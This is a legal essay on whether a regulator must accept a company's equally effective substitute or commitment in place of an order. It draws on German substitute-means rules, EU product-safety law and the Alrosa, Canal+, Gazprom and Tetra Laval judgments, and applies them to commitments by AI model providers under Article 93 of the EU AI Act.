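Grupp and Stelkens (2024), in *Baumfällig (Kurzlösung)*, apply the Berlin rule in a model answer to a law-school problem. An accident has left a chestnut tree unstable, and the next heavy rain could bring it down on the street. When the district office inspects the site, the owner refuses to do anything. The office then orders her to fell the tree within ten days and warns that it will otherwise have the tree felled at her expense. Felling would cost €300, but the owner is attached to the tree and would rather pay a specialist €3,500 to repair it. The specialist is not available for a month.

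The order is lawful, even though a repair would save the tree. In the longer version of the answer, *Baumfällig (Lösungsvorschlag)*, Grupp and Stelkens explain that the office only has to pick the means an average person would find least burdensome, and most people would rather spend €300 than €3,500. The office does not have to investigate how the owner feels about a fairly ordinary chestnut, especially when she said nothing about it during the visit. (They suspect that a pet would be different.)

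The owner therefore has to ask to do the repair instead. She can ask in any form, but if she doesn't ask, the office can leave the order as it is, even if it realises that she would prefer the repair. She also has to offer something equally effective, and a repair in a month's time seems less effective than felling the tree in ten days. Grupp and Stelkens resolve this by looking at when the danger arises. The office allowed ten days, so it did not think the tree had to come down at once, and the tree becomes an immediate threat only when the ground softens. The repair is therefore equally effective if someone stands ready throughout the month, at the owner's expense, to fell the tree as soon as the ground softens. If she arranges this, the office must allow the repair and extend the deadline.

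The owner does not have to show that the repair burdens her less than felling. It costs her more than ten times as much, but her preference for it is enough. Under the necessity test, a company must show that its commitment is a lighter burden than the order. With a right like the owner's, it would not have to show this, so it could add safeguards until its offer was as reliable as the order without weakening its case.

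### The order stays in force

The office does not have to withdraw the felling order when it allows the repair. According to Grupp and Stelkens, it can still enforce the order if the repair never happens, and it can attach conditions to cover the month of waiting. If the specialist doesn't turn up, the office does not need to open a new case or negotiate a new promise.

The owner therefore has a right to choose how to remove the danger, but the authority can still compel her to remove it. A commitment under Article 93, by contrast, replaces an order, and the Commission probably cannot fine a provider merely for breaking it. If the Commission followed the Berlin model in the malicious-software example, it would order the filter, let the provider try an equally effective alternative, and enforce the original order if the alternative failed.

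Grupp and Stelkens argue that the owner's offer does not make the order unlawful from the start, because the office knew nothing of the repair when it made the order. In their view, she instead has a right to have the order changed. If the office refuses, they think she should ask the court for an interim ruling that protects her right to the repair, although they accept that asking the court to suspend the order is also defensible. The office thus has a duty to accept her offer, but the argument about commitments concludes that the regulator may not issue the order at all.

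The timing also differs. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the person concerned can make the request until the deadline for carrying out the order passes or, if the authority set none, until the period for suing ends. Bavaria's article sets no deadline. In both states, the right is designed for someone who has already received an order. A model provider can offer commitments earlier, before the Commission requests measures. At that stage, a German owner could rely only on the ordinary rules on proportionality.

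### Showing that the substitute would work

Section 21 does not say who must prove that a substitute is equally effective. In practice, the person who proposes it must do most of the work of showing this. If the tree owner asks a court for urgent protection, she has to make a credible case that she is entitled to the repair, which includes showing that it would work. Two disputes over dangerous buildings suggest what judges expect. The judges in both cases applied ordinary proportionality rather than the substitute rule, but they had to make much the same comparison.

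The first, VG Augsburg's *Bauaufsichtliche Anordnung gegenüber Wohnungseigentümergemeinschaft zum Schutz einer Gasleitung* (2025), is a Bavarian administrative court's ruling on a derelict car park. A builder had started adding flats on top of it and then abandoned them, and pieces of brick had been falling from the unfinished storeys. A gas pipe ran below them, covered only by a metal grating. The city ordered the owners' association to protect the pipe with a suitable structure. The owners replied that it would be better to move the boiler room, and the pipe with it.

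The judges rejected this for several reasons. The city's file contained no concrete offer with a timetable from the owners. The owners were also suing one another, and their disputes had already held up the building's demolition, so the city did not have to work out the alternative for them. Moving the pipe would have interrupted the neighbourhood's gas supply, at least briefly, and it wasn't obvious that moving a boiler room would burden the owners less than covering a pipe. The judges ruled in urgent proceedings after a summary examination, and the ruling went to appeal.

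The owners' general proposal to do something else did not change the order, but their specific objection to its eight-week deadline did. Their engineer explained that the work would take at least 59 working days, and the city found this plausible and extended the deadline to mid-August.

In the other dispute, VG Cottbus' *Sofortvollzug einer Ordnungsverfügung zum Rückbau einer baulichen Anlage* (2019), the co-owner of two decaying buildings in Brandenburg offered to fence them off instead of partly demolishing them. Part of the roof had already collapsed. A fence would keep people off the site but would not stop masonry from falling onto the plots next door, so it dealt with only part of the danger. The co-owner had also told the court that a barrier he put up earlier had been removed, which the judges treated as evidence against his proposal.

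The Bavarian guidance on the police act, *Zu Art. 5 (Ermessen, Wahl der Mittel)*, allows a substitute only if it is equally suitable and places no heavier burden on third parties. A software company that offered to stop hackers by switching off all coding help in Europe might meet the first requirement but fail the second, because customers who write ordinary code would lose that help too.

### Orders that leave the means open

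The Augsburg owners also complained that the order was too vague because it did not specify how heavy an impact the structure had to withstand. VG Augsburg answered that an authority may set only the aim and let the person under the order choose the means. In some cases proportionality may require this, because it leaves the person more freedom. The judges thought it also made practical sense here, since the owners knew the condition of their building better than the city. The owners had to submit a structural engineer's calculations and plans before work began, but the city did not have to approve them.

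This weakens the case for commitments. An order that requires only a result leaves the company as free as a commitment would to find a cheaper way of reaching it. The Commission could order a provider to stop its model from producing working exploit code for anonymous users, and leave the choice of filter to the provider's engineers. The provider would then have less reason to argue that only a commitment lets it use its own expertise.

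The drawback of ordering a result is that compliance can be hard to check. Anyone can see whether a pipe is covered, and an engineer can calculate how much weight the cover will bear. But a provider and the AI Office might disagree for months about whether a model is now safe enough, and the order might be too vague to enforce. The Office might then prefer to require a specific filter, which would give the provider more reason to want a right to propose a different one.

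### Recalls and other corrective action

German product-safety law once went further than section 21 by letting a company's own action prevent an order altogether. Under section 8 of the Equipment and Product Safety Act of 2004, authorities had to refrain from measures to the extent that the responsible company's own measures ensured that the danger was averted. For example, if a manufacturer averted the danger from overheating kettles by stopping sales, writing to every buyer and paying refunds, the authority could not order a recall.

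The Product Safety Act that replaced this law in 2011 contained two narrower rules. First, an authority could itself warn the public only if the company had not issued a warning, or taken another equally effective measure, in time. Second, the authority had to withdraw or change an order promptly once the company proved that it had taken effective measures. The second rule made clear that the company had the burden of proof, and it covered only measures already taken. A kettle maker that merely promised a recall could not have used it.

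EU law had a weaker version of this rule. Article 8(2) of Directive 2001/95, the General Product Safety Directive, required national authorities to act in proportion to the seriousness of the risk and, in doing so, to encourage voluntary action by producers and distributors. If that action was unsatisfactory or insufficient, the authorities were to organise or order a recall where necessary, but only as a last resort.

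This passage probably supports the argument for commitments more than any other in EU product safety legislation, since it treats an official recall as a measure for when the company's own efforts fall short. But an authority can encourage voluntary action without being obliged to wait for it. The producers' action was also voluntary only in the sense that no authority had ordered it yet, because they already had a legal duty to sell only safe products and to be able to respond to risks, including through a recall.

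Regulation 2023/988, which replaced the directive on 13 December 2024, relies more on direct duties. A manufacturer that has reason to believe its product is dangerous must immediately take corrective measures, inform consumers and notify the authorities. Authorities may still promote voluntary memoranda of understanding, in which companies promise to do more for product safety. These do not change the companies' legal duties, and a company cannot use one to prevent an order.

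For enforcement, the regulation borrows much of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. Under Article 16 of that law, an authority that finds a dangerous product requires the company to take appropriate and proportionate corrective action within a set period. If the company fails to act, or the risk persists, the authority must ensure that the product is withdrawn, recalled, banned or restricted. Article 19 provides for withdrawal or recall when the risk is serious and no other effective means would eliminate it. The company still gets the first chance to fix the problem, but now usually because an authority has told it to. This is closer to the chestnut tree than to the German act of 2004. Article 94 of the AI Act gives model providers the hearing rights from Regulation 2019/1020, but not this sequence of steps.

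### Does a German rule show a general principle of EU law?

A company facing the Commission cannot rely on section 21 directly, since a German state's statute does not bind an EU institution. It would have to argue that the statute expresses a general principle of EU law. That argument has some basis, because EU judges have long drawn general principles from legal traditions that the member states share, and German law strongly influenced the EU's version of proportionality. If German legislators thought that fairness to the person under an order required a right to substitute an equally effective means, perhaps EU judges should read the same right into the necessity test.

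The structure of the North Rhine-Westphalian act suggests, however, that proportionality does not include a right to substitute. Section 15 obliges authorities to choose the measure likely to burden the individual and the public least. If that duty included a right to substitute, section 21, which grants that right, would have been unnecessary. One could object that legislators often spell out what a principle already implies, and that section 21 only explains how to apply section 15 to people with unusual preferences. But on Grupp and Stelkens's account, the felling order satisfies the general duty before the owner makes any request, so the right to the repair adds to proportionality as German authorities ordinarily apply it.

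The Court of Justice is also cautious about turning particular rules into general principles. In Akzo Nobel (2010), it refused to extend the confidentiality of lawyers' advice to in-house lawyers, partly because it found no predominant trend among the member states towards doing so. A company claiming a general right to substitute would therefore need to find rules like section 21 well beyond Germany. In Audiolux (2009), minority shareholders cited scattered provisions of EU company law as evidence of a general principle of equal treatment. The Court held that provisions limited to defined situations were not enough, and that a rule as detailed as the one the shareholders wanted was for legislators to make. A right to substitute faces the same objection, since it needs rules on who asks, by when, and what happens to the order in the meantime. The product-safety rules give little support for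 such a right, because they too cover a defined field and EU lawmakers have since rewritten them.

The German rule is therefore weak evidence that EU law already contains a duty to accept an equally effective substitute, but better evidence that legislators could create one without leaving the public unprotected, as long as the order remains available if the substitute fails. The Augsburg judges' point about fixing the aim and leaving the means open should be easier to carry over into EU law, because they derived it from proportionality itself. A provider could use the same reasoning to ask the Commission for an order that sets a result and lets the provider's engineers choose the filter.

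## Alrosa and De Beers: how closely courts review commitments

The EU ruling closest to the question concerns rough diamonds and arose under Regulation 1/2003, which gives the Commission two ways to close a competition case. Under Article 7, the Commission can find that a company broke the rules and order it to stop. Under Article 9, a company facing such an order can offer commitments to meet the concerns in the Commission's preliminary assessment. The Commission "may" then make them binding and conclude that it has no further grounds for action, without finding an infringement. Article 93(3) of the AI Act follows the same pattern.

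Commitments under competition law are easier to enforce than those under the AI Act. The Commission can reopen the case if the facts change materially, or if the company breaks its commitments or supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. It can also fine the company up to 10% of its turnover for the breach alone.

### A supply agreement between rivals

De Beers was the world's largest producer of rough diamonds, and the Russian company Alrosa was the second largest. According to *Diamonds are Forever* (Gerard, 2007), a case note by a lawyer whose firm represented Alrosa, the two companies had had an exclusive supply relationship for some 50 years. In December 2001 they signed a new five-year agreement, which would start once the Commission had confirmed that it was lawful. De Beers would buy $800 million of diamonds a year, which was about half of Alrosa's production and all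 its exports outside the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics.

According to the Opinion of Advocate General Kokott (2009) in *Commission v Alrosa*, the Commission opened two cases after the companies notified the agreement in 2002: one against both companies for an anti-competitive agreement, and one against De Beers alone for abuse of a dominant position. Not being a party to the second case later limited Alrosa's rights.

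In December 2004 the two companies jointly offered to reduce their trade from $700 million in 2005 to $275 million in 2010 and to cap it there. The Commission published the offer for comment, known as a market test, and 21 third parties replied. A large majority wanted De Beers to buy nothing from Alrosa. In October 2005 the Commission told the companies to offer to end their trade completely from 2009. Gerard reports that it would adopt a formal decision, possibly with fines, if they did not do so by 30 November.

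De Beers, Alrosa's largest customer, made that offer without Alrosa. The Commission's announcement, *Kroes breekt diamantmonopolie De Beers open*, lists purchases from Alrosa of $600 million in 2006, $500 million in 2007, $400 million in 2008 and nothing from 2009, with a trustee to monitor compliance. De Beers submitted the final text on 25 January 2006, and the Commission made it binding on 22 February.

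### The General Court looks for gentler solutions

Alrosa sued, and in *Case T-170/06* (2007) the Court of First Instance, the lower EU court now called the General Court, annulled the Commission's decision. The Commission had argued that it could take De Beers' offer at face value because De Beers had made it voluntarily. The court answered that an offer takes legal effect only through the Commission's decision, so that decision must be proportionate like any other.

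The judges then applied the least-onerous rule in full. On Gerard's account, they took the Commission to be aiming both to let Alrosa become an effective competitor and to give other buyers an alternative source of diamonds. Neither aim required a permanent end to all trade between the two companies. The Commission could have stopped De Beers from reserving all or a material part of Alrosa's output while still letting it buy some diamonds. The judges thought the joint offer looked capable of meeting the concerns, and they discussed Alrosa's idea of auctioning some of its diamonds each year to the highest bidder. If an offer fell short, they said, the companies could have amended it, perhaps at the Commission's suggestion. The Commission also could not ask for a commitment that went further than an order under Article 7 could.

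The judges also found that the Commission had breached Alrosa's right to be heard. They held that the Commission had in practice treated the two cases as one, so Alrosa should have had a party's rights in both. The Commission had also given Alrosa the third parties' comments too late for it to reply effectively or work out a new joint offer.

This judgment would have helped a company that wanted the Commission to accept its commitment. If judges look for less burdensome solutions themselves and expect the regulator to help fix an inadequate offer, they could easily also ask why the regulator ordered a filter that the company had already offered to install.

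### Kokott's Opinion

The Commission appealed, and Kokott advised the Court of Justice to reverse. She accepted that decisions under Article 9 must be proportionate. Article 9, unlike Article 7, does not mention proportionality, but it is a general principle that applies to every act of the EU institutions.

She disagreed with the General Court about how much the principle demands. Article 9 is meant to resolve competition problems quickly and spare the Commission a long investigation. She therefore concluded that the Commission may reject any offer that is not "manifestly appropriate". It does not have to accept an offer if it would need a thorough examination to tell whether the offer would work.

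On necessity, Kokott presumed that a commitment is not too heavy for the company that volunteered it, but she did not extend this presumption to outsiders such as Alrosa. In her view, the Commission must protect outsiders by checking whether any alternative it knows of would solve the problem with less harm to them. It does not have to search for alternatives, and it can disregard any that are not equally appropriate.

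The Commission therefore had to compare the joint offer with De Beers' own offer. Kokott thought it had done so, though it had reported the results of the market test "extremely briefly". She found its conclusion reasonable because De Beers was Alrosa's competitor as well as its customer, and a dominant producer that regularly buys up its main rival's output can influence supply and prices across the market. An auction would not remove the danger, because De Beers could bid high to keep the diamonds away from other buyers, a possibility the General Court had not considered.

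She also explained that the Commission makes no manifest error by adopting any assessment the evidence reasonably supports, even if the judges would prefer another. The General Court had written that the joint offer would reduce the risks to competition. In Kokott's view, the court should have established that the offer would eliminate them.

Alrosa had relied on Automec (1992), in which the General Court held that the Commission may not impose its own choice on a company when several measures would bring an infringement to an end. In her Opinion, Kokott did not dispute that rule, but said it did not apply because the diamond case offered no choice between equally good solutions. A company whose offer was as good as the order could therefore still try to rely on Automec, even though Alrosa's attempt failed.

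### The Court of Justice reverses

On 29 June 2010 the Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment and upheld the Commission's decision. The official summary of *European Commission v Alrosa Company Ltd* (2010) divides the relevant reasoning into four groups of paragraphs.

In paragraphs 38 to 42, the Court of Justice explains why the proportionality test is less strict under Article 9. Article 7 applies when the Commission has found an infringement and is ending it, and it expressly requires remedies to be proportionate and necessary. Under Article 9, the Commission has made only a preliminary assessment and examines what companies offer. It must check that the commitments address its concerns and that the companies "have not offered less onerous commitments that also address those concerns adequately", and it must consider third parties' interests. The courts review its assessment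 only for manifest error.

In paragraphs 46 to 49, the Court of Justice rejected the General Court's view that a commitment may not go further than an order. Companies that offer commitments knowingly accept that they may concede more than the Commission could have ordered. In return, they avoid a finding of infringement and a possible fine. The Court added that other companies can still protect their rights against the company that gave the commitment.

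According to paragraphs 60 to 67, the Commission does not have to look for gentler solutions beyond those the companies offer. The General Court could have found a manifest error only if the Commission's conclusion was obviously unfounded given the facts the Commission had established. Instead, the General Court considered alternatives and possible adjustments, decided for itself that they would work, and replaced the Commission's assessment of a complex market with its own.

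Paragraphs 88 to 94 concern the right to be heard. Alrosa was only an interested third party in the case against De Beers, and would have had a party's rights there only if the Commission had split the proceedings without an objective reason. In paragraph 94, the Court inferred from the text of Article 9 that the Commission has "a wide discretion" to accept or reject an offer. The Commission therefore did not have to justify rejecting the joint offer or suggest that Alrosa make a new one.

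The Court of Justice of the European Union then decided the case itself. According to its press release, *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2010), Alrosa had not shown that De Beers' commitments manifestly went beyond what was necessary.

The second check in the first group of paragraphs preserves a limited least-onerous rule. Suppose a model provider offers either to install a filter or to withdraw its model's coding features altogether. If the filter would adequately meet the concerns, the Commission may not make the withdrawal binding. But the rule applies only to the choice between commitments. The Court did not discuss what happens if the Commission refuses both offers and issues an order.

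### The critics

The judgment had a hostile reception. The economist Frédéric Jenny, who chaired the OECD's competition committee for many years, called it the Court's "worst decision" in the title of a 2015 article. Gerard (2010) was more measured in *Alrosa, negotiated procedures and the procedural economy/due process conundrum*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's competition law blog. He disclosed, however, that he had once been a junior member of Alrosa's legal team.

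Gerard doubted that the commitments were voluntary. The Commission had told the companies what it expected them to offer, and the alternative was formal proceedings and perhaps a fine of many millions of euros. Alrosa had not offered any such commitments. Kokott had already answered part of this objection by arguing that continuing a lawful investigation, even one that may end in a fine, is a legitimate way to protect competition, and that De Beers was free to refuse and defend itself. That seems a fair answer about De Beers, but it is a poor one about Alrosa, which had no such choice. Kokott accepted that De Beers' consent could not guarantee Alrosa's interests.

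Gerard also asked how a court can review the Commission's conclusions without considering alternatives, especially when the claimant has proposed some. According to Kokott's Opinion, judges may still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion. In her view, the General Court went wrong because it never showed where the evidence failed to support the Commission's conclusion. That is a reasonable criticism of the 2007 judgment, but it does not fully answer Gerard's question, because judges can hardly tell whether the Commission had good grounds for calling an offer inadequate without considering how the offer would have worked.

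Cengiz (2011) argued that the standard of review defers too much to the Commission and protects too little against misuse of its powers. Cavicchi similarly concluded that any limits would have to come more from the Commission's self-restraint than from the courts. Defenders of the judgment can reply that a company unhappy with the terms can withdraw its offer and make the Commission prove an infringement. A court can then review the order under the stricter rules of Article 7. Few companies may want to run that risk, but the option gives them some bargaining power.

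*Best and even better practices in commitment procedures after Alrosa* (*Common Market Law Review*, 2012) argued that the judgment had removed practically all constraints on the Commission when it accepts commitments. The article focused more on the effects on the law than on individual companies. It predicted that the Commission would settle more cases and decide fewer, particularly in new areas where a ruling would be most useful. Companies would have to guess their duties from earlier settlements, which do not establish what the law is, and the Commission would have more discretion in the next negotiation. A partial answer is that national courts can still find an agreement unlawful after the Commission has settled a case about it, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Gasorba* (2017).

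Most of this criticism does little to help a company that wants its offer accepted. The critics feared that the Commission would obtain too many commitments, or excessive ones, and a duty to accept adequate offers would increase the number of settlements. The 2012 article proposed either stricter limits on the commitment procedure or more discretion for the Commission in designing orders, and the second proposal would make it harder to argue that an order is unlawful. Cengiz's call for closer review helps such a company more, because a duty to accept would have little effect if judges never examined whether the offer was as good as the order.

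### Groupe Canal+ and Gazprom

Ten years later, the Court of Justice limited the Commission's freedom to accept commitments. Its *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 9 December 2020* (2020), known as Groupe Canal+, concerned contracts between American film studios and European pay-television broadcasters. Clauses in Paramount's contracts restricted broadcasters from selling to customers in other countries who approached them. Paramount offered to stop using and enforcing these clauses throughout the European Economic Area, and in 2016 the Commission made the offer binding for five years. But Paramount's contract with the French broadcaster Groupe Canal+ guaranteed Canal+ exclusive rights in France, among other places. Canal+ had offered no commitments, and the Commission was not investigating it.

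The Court of Justice repeated the test from Alrosa and added that a commitment must not make third parties' contractual rights "meaningless". The General Court had thought that Canal+ could protect itself by suing Paramount in a national court. The Court of Justice disagreed, because a national court may not order a company to break commitments that the Commission has made binding, or declare the clauses lawful while the Commission could still reopen the case. The Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision.

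The Court distinguished Alrosa on the facts. The diamond agreement was to take effect only if the Commission cleared it, whereas Canal+'s contract was unconditional and already in force. But the Canal+ ruling still narrows the assurance in Alrosa that outsiders can protect their rights elsewhere. The Court also annulled the decision without questioning whether Paramount's commitments would restore competition, which shows that deference on economic questions does not protect every commitment decision.

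Canal+ gives a regulator a good reason to refuse some effective offers. A model provider might offer to shut out hackers by cutting off every small software firm that builds on its model, including firms whose contracts guarantee them access. The AI Office could refuse this offer even if it would work. But it might not learn of the contracts in time, because Article 93 does not require it to publish an offer for comment, whereas the Commission must do so in competition cases.

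In the Gazprom case, the complaint was that a commitment did too little. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 26 September 2024* (2024) sets out the facts. The Commission suspected the Russian gas company of dividing up markets in eight countries of Central and Eastern Europe, charging unfair prices in five of them, and making gas supplies to Bulgaria and Poland depend on concessions over pipelines. Gazprom's offer included removing restrictions on reselling gas across borders and letting customers demand price reviews, with arbitration if the two sides could not agree within 120 days. After a market test that drew 44 responses, Gazprom improved its offer, and the Commission made it binding in 2018.

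The commitments did not cover the Yamal pipeline in Poland because, the Commission explained, further investigation had not confirmed its concern. The Polish regulator had found that an independent operator, not Gazprom, controlled investment in the Polish section, and relations between governments might largely explain how the companies had behaved. PGNiG, the Polish gas company that had complained about the pipeline, challenged the decision, but the General Court rejected its challenge in T-616/18 (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses the action brought against a decision*, 2022). On appeal, Advocate General Rantos supported manifest error review and saw no duty for the Commission to justify dropping an objection (Lexis+, *CJEU Advocate General in C‑255/22 P*). The Court of Justice upheld the commitments decision in September 2024 (LexisNexis, *EU competition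 update, 26 September 2024*, 2024).

Alrosa showed how hard it is to challenge a commitment as excessive, and after Gazprom it looks about as hard to challenge one as too weak. Gazprom also helps companies in negotiations, because an offer has to address only the concerns that remain when the regulator makes its decision, not every concern it raised at the start. If the AI Office began with five concerns about a model and its evaluation confirmed two, a commitment could be adequate without addressing the other three.

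### An accepted commitment and a refused one

Alrosa was a third party complaining that a commitment the Commission had accepted was too heavy. There was no order in the case, so nobody argued that an order was unlawful because the Commission had refused a commitment. The sentence about wide discretion comes from the judgment's section on the right to be heard. The Commission had already concluded that the joint offer would not solve the problem, so the judges did not need to decide whether it could have rejected an offer that it considered good enough.

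Paragraph 94 would still be the Commission's best authority against a duty to accept. The Grand Chamber, the large panel of judges that hears important cases, wrote it in general terms and based it on the wording of Article 9, which says "may", as Article 93 does. The Commission also cannot accept an inadequate commitment, so if it had to accept every adequate one, its only discretion would be in judging adequacy. The Court may have meant only that, but "a wide discretion" to accept or reject would be an odd way to say it.

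A company would do better to challenge the order than the refusal of its commitments. The Court relaxed proportionality for commitments because companies volunteer them. An order is imposed, so the stricter test under Article 7 applies, and the company can argue that the order is not "necessary" when it has offered to do the same thing. The Commission would answer that Articles 7 and 9 have different objectives, since only an Article 7 order comes with a finding that the company broke the law. As in Fedesa, an alternative that leaves out one of the authority's aims is not equally effective. In competition law, the Commission probably has the better argument, at least when it has a genuine reason for wanting the finding.

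The same paragraph poses a problem for the weaker duty to consider an offer, since the Court said that the Commission did not have to justify rejecting the joint commitments. But that ruling concerned Alrosa, an outsider asking why an offer made in a different case had been rejected. A company that receives an order is entitled to reasons for it, and can argue that they do not explain why the order was necessary if they never mention its offer. Kokott would have required some explanation even for Alrosa, because Alrosa could not otherwise comment sensibly on whether De Beers' commitments were proportionate. She accepted that the Commission could give this explanation orally.

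### From diamonds to safety risks

Some of the reasoning in Alrosa would apply easily to the AI Act. The Court deferred to the Commission because predicting how a diamond market will develop is difficult, and judges are unlikely to be more comfortable predicting whether a filter will stop skilled hackers. A provider that argued that its filter was as good as the Commission's would probably fail, as Alrosa did with its argument about its auctions.

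The argument about different objectives is harder to apply to Article 93. An order for mitigation under Article 93(1)(b) needs no finding of infringement, so, like a commitment, it aims to reduce the risk. A provider could therefore argue that the two are true alternatives, unlike decisions under Articles 7 and 9, and that a court should compare them under the ordinary necessity test. This is probably a provider's best way to distinguish Alrosa.

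Kokott's argument about saving effort is also somewhat weaker under the AI Act. In competition law, a commitment spares the Commission much of the investigation it would need for an order. By the time the Commission can order mitigation under the AI Act, the AI Office has already done much of that work in its evaluation. So the Commission could not easily refuse an offer merely because checking it would take a thorough investigation. But it might still need new tests, since the evaluation would have examined the model without the filter the provider is now offering.

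Other differences favour the regulator. In 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for breaking a commitment to offer Windows users a choice of web browser. A commitment under Article 93 probably carries no such fine, so it is less reliable than the commitments the Court had in mind in Alrosa. Mistakes under Article 93 may also be harder to correct. The Commission let De Beers keep buying from Alrosa for three years, and could have reopened the case if the commitments had failed. But reopening a case would not undo the harm if a weak filter helped someone write software that shut down a hospital's computers.

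A court might therefore keep Kokott's requirement that an offer be manifestly appropriate, but justify it by the danger of a mistake instead of the work it saves. To meet that standard, a provider would have to send both a description of its filter and results from outside testers who had tried to get past it, ideally using the same attacks as the AI Office's own evaluation.

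## Tetra Laval: a merger regulator must consider the commitments offered

The Commission has much less freedom to refuse commitments in merger control than it had in Alrosa. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Commission and wait for its approval. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), the Merger Regulation, requires the Commission to ban a merger that would "significantly impede effective competition" and approve one that would not. If the companies offer commitments, the Commission must apply this test to the merger as the commitments would change it.

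Suppose two paint makers want to merge, and the only problem is that together they would sell nearly all the marine paint in Europe. If they offer to sell one of their marine-paint businesses to a capable rival, the Commission must assess the merger without that business. If the changed merger passes the test, the Commission "shall" approve it under Article 8(2) of the regulation, as Simon Vande Walle explains in his guide *Remedies in EU Merger Control*. Under the competition rule in Alrosa and Article 93 of the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission only "may" accept commitments.

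### Between approval and a ban

The Commission can take longer to review a merger when the companies offer commitments. According to a flowchart in the European Commission's *EU Competition Law* (2014), a collection of the merger rules, the first phase of review lasts 25 working days, or 35 if the companies offer commitments. If the Commission still has serious doubts, it opens a second phase of 90 working days, or 105 if the companies offer commitments after day 55. Extensions can bring this phase to 125 working days. The Commission then approves the merger, approves it with conditions or prohibits it.

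Commitments are the only option between unconditional approval and a ban, because the Commission can attach conditions to an approval only if the companies have offered them. If they offer nothing and the merger would harm competition, the Commission has to ban it.

An offer must remove the competition problem entirely, and soon. Vande Walle describes two offers that the Commission rejected partly because they would take too long or might never take effect. Siemens, which wanted to combine its rail business with Alstom's, offered a licence for signalling software, but the licensee would probably have needed several years to move the software to its own platform. Ryanair, in its bid for Aer Lingus, offered to make Aer Lingus's Heathrow landing slots available to others, but some minority shareholders could veto the transfer. A model provider would face the same objection if its filter worked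 only after every cloud company hosting the model had agreed to install it.

The Commission can fine companies that break a merger commitment and, depending on which term they break, can also revoke its approval or order them to undo the merger. Accepting a merger commitment is therefore less risky than accepting one under Article 93 of the AI Act, which probably doesn't let the Commission fine a provider for breaking it.

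### Tetra's promises

The leading case on refused merger commitments concerns drinks packaging. The Court of First Instance's *Tetra Laval BV v Commission of the European Communities* (2002) sets out the background. Tetra Laval owned Tetra Pak, the world leader in cartons for liquid food. In March 2001 it bid €50 a share for Sidel, a French company that led the world in stretch blow moulding machines, which make plastic bottles. An exception for public bids let Tetra Laval buy the shares before the Commission had decided whether to allow the merger, provided it did not vote with them. It acquired about 95% of the company.

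The two companies mostly sold different products but shared some customers. Juice producers, for example, could use either cartons or plastic bottles. The Commission feared that Tetra would use its dominance in cartons to win customers for Sidel's machines, a practice called leveraging. A producer moving partly to plastic would still need cartons, so Tetra could sell the two together, or offer loyalty rebates or very low prices to customers who also bought from Sidel. Smaller machine makers might then disappear. The Commission also thought that buying Sidel would strengthen Tetra's position in cartons by removing a potential competitor.

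Tetra offered to sell its business in preforms, the small plastic tubes that these machines blow into bottles. It also made promises about its conduct, including one not to offer cartons and Sidel machines jointly, according to a case note on Mondaq. Competition lawyers call the sale a structural commitment, because it changes what a company owns, and the promises behavioural commitments, because they change how the company acts. The Commission refused on principle to consider the behavioural promises, partly because it thought compliance would be hard to monitor. It banned the merger on 30 October 2001 and later ordered Tetra to sell its Sidel shares.

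### The refusal to look

Tetra sued, and the Court of First Instance annulled the ban a year later. The Commission appealed, but the European Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in *Commission of the European Communities v Tetra Laval BV* (2005). The judges held that it is "immaterial" whether a commitment counts as behavioural or structural, as long as it would prevent the merger from creating or strengthening a dominant position. A promise not to use a trade mark for some time, or to give competitors access to part of a factory's capacity, might do that. The Commission therefore had to examine what Tetra's promises would achieve.

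The Commission won one argument on appeal. The lower court had wanted it to consider whether Tetra would avoid leveraging because some of the practices were illegal. The Court of Justice agreed that illegality can reduce a company's incentive to misbehave, but thought it too speculative for the Commission to work out for every merger how likely detection would be and what penalties might follow in each country. The lower court's error did not restore the ban, because the annulment rested on the Commission's refusal to take account of Tetra's commitments, as Agence Europe reported on the day of the ruling.

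So a regulator doesn't have to calculate how far the general law will deter a company, but it does have to consider a specific promise the company makes. The distinction seems sensible, because officials can assess a promise not to make joint offers by reading its terms and asking who would check Tetra's sales contracts. In the malicious-software example, pointing out that Article 55 of the AI Act already obliges the provider to reduce systemic risks would do little to persuade the regulator. The provider would do better to offer a particular filter and name the people who will test it.

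The ruling changed the Commission's practice, at least formally. Under its previous method, the Commission was supposed to reject even carefully drafted long-term promises about conduct, according to Wilmer Cutler Pickering Hale and Dorr's *Antitrust and Competition Law Update* (2005), a law firm's briefing. Another firm, Hogan Lovells, read the judgment as requiring the Commission to make a genuine attempt to analyse whether such promises are adequate.

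The ruling did not stop the Commission from preferring structural commitments, and the Commission has some evidence for that preference. In 2005 it published a study of 96 merger remedies from the late 1990s. Vande Walle reports that the Commission judged 57% of them effective, 24% partly effective and 7% ineffective, and could not tell for the rest. Commitments to give competitors access to, for example, a network or a technology did worst, with 40% effective. These figures are only a rough guide because they came mainly from interviews. They would justify examining any access commitment closely, but a rule against all such commitments would also have excluded the 40% that worked, which is a good practical reason for the Court's approach.

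This may be the most useful part of the case for AI providers. Almost everything a provider can offer under Article 93 is a behavioural commitment, such as running a filter, continuing to test it, limiting who can use a feature or reporting attacks. If the Commission refused a commitment on the ground that it never accepts promises about future conduct from AI companies, the provider could cite Tetra Laval against it. The refusal would be easier to defend if the Commission's reason was that testers had got past this provider's filter in an afternoon.

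### Evidence about the future

The Court of Justice also said that when the Commission bans a merger, judges must allow for its discretion in economic matters but check that its evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and that it can support the conclusion. Kokott listed the same checks in Alrosa, where she argued that the lower court had gone beyond them. In Tetra Laval, the Commission's case failed these checks. LawFuel, a legal news site, quotes the judges as calling the evidence "insufficient, incomplete, insignificant and inconsistent".

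The Commission's theory depended on several predictions. Drinks producers had to move from cartons to plastic, Tetra had to pressure them, they had to give in, and Sidel's rivals had to lose enough business for Sidel to become dominant. The Commission expected this to happen by 2005. The Court described such chains of cause and effect as "dimly discernible, uncertain and difficult to establish", and concluded that this made the quality of the evidence especially important.

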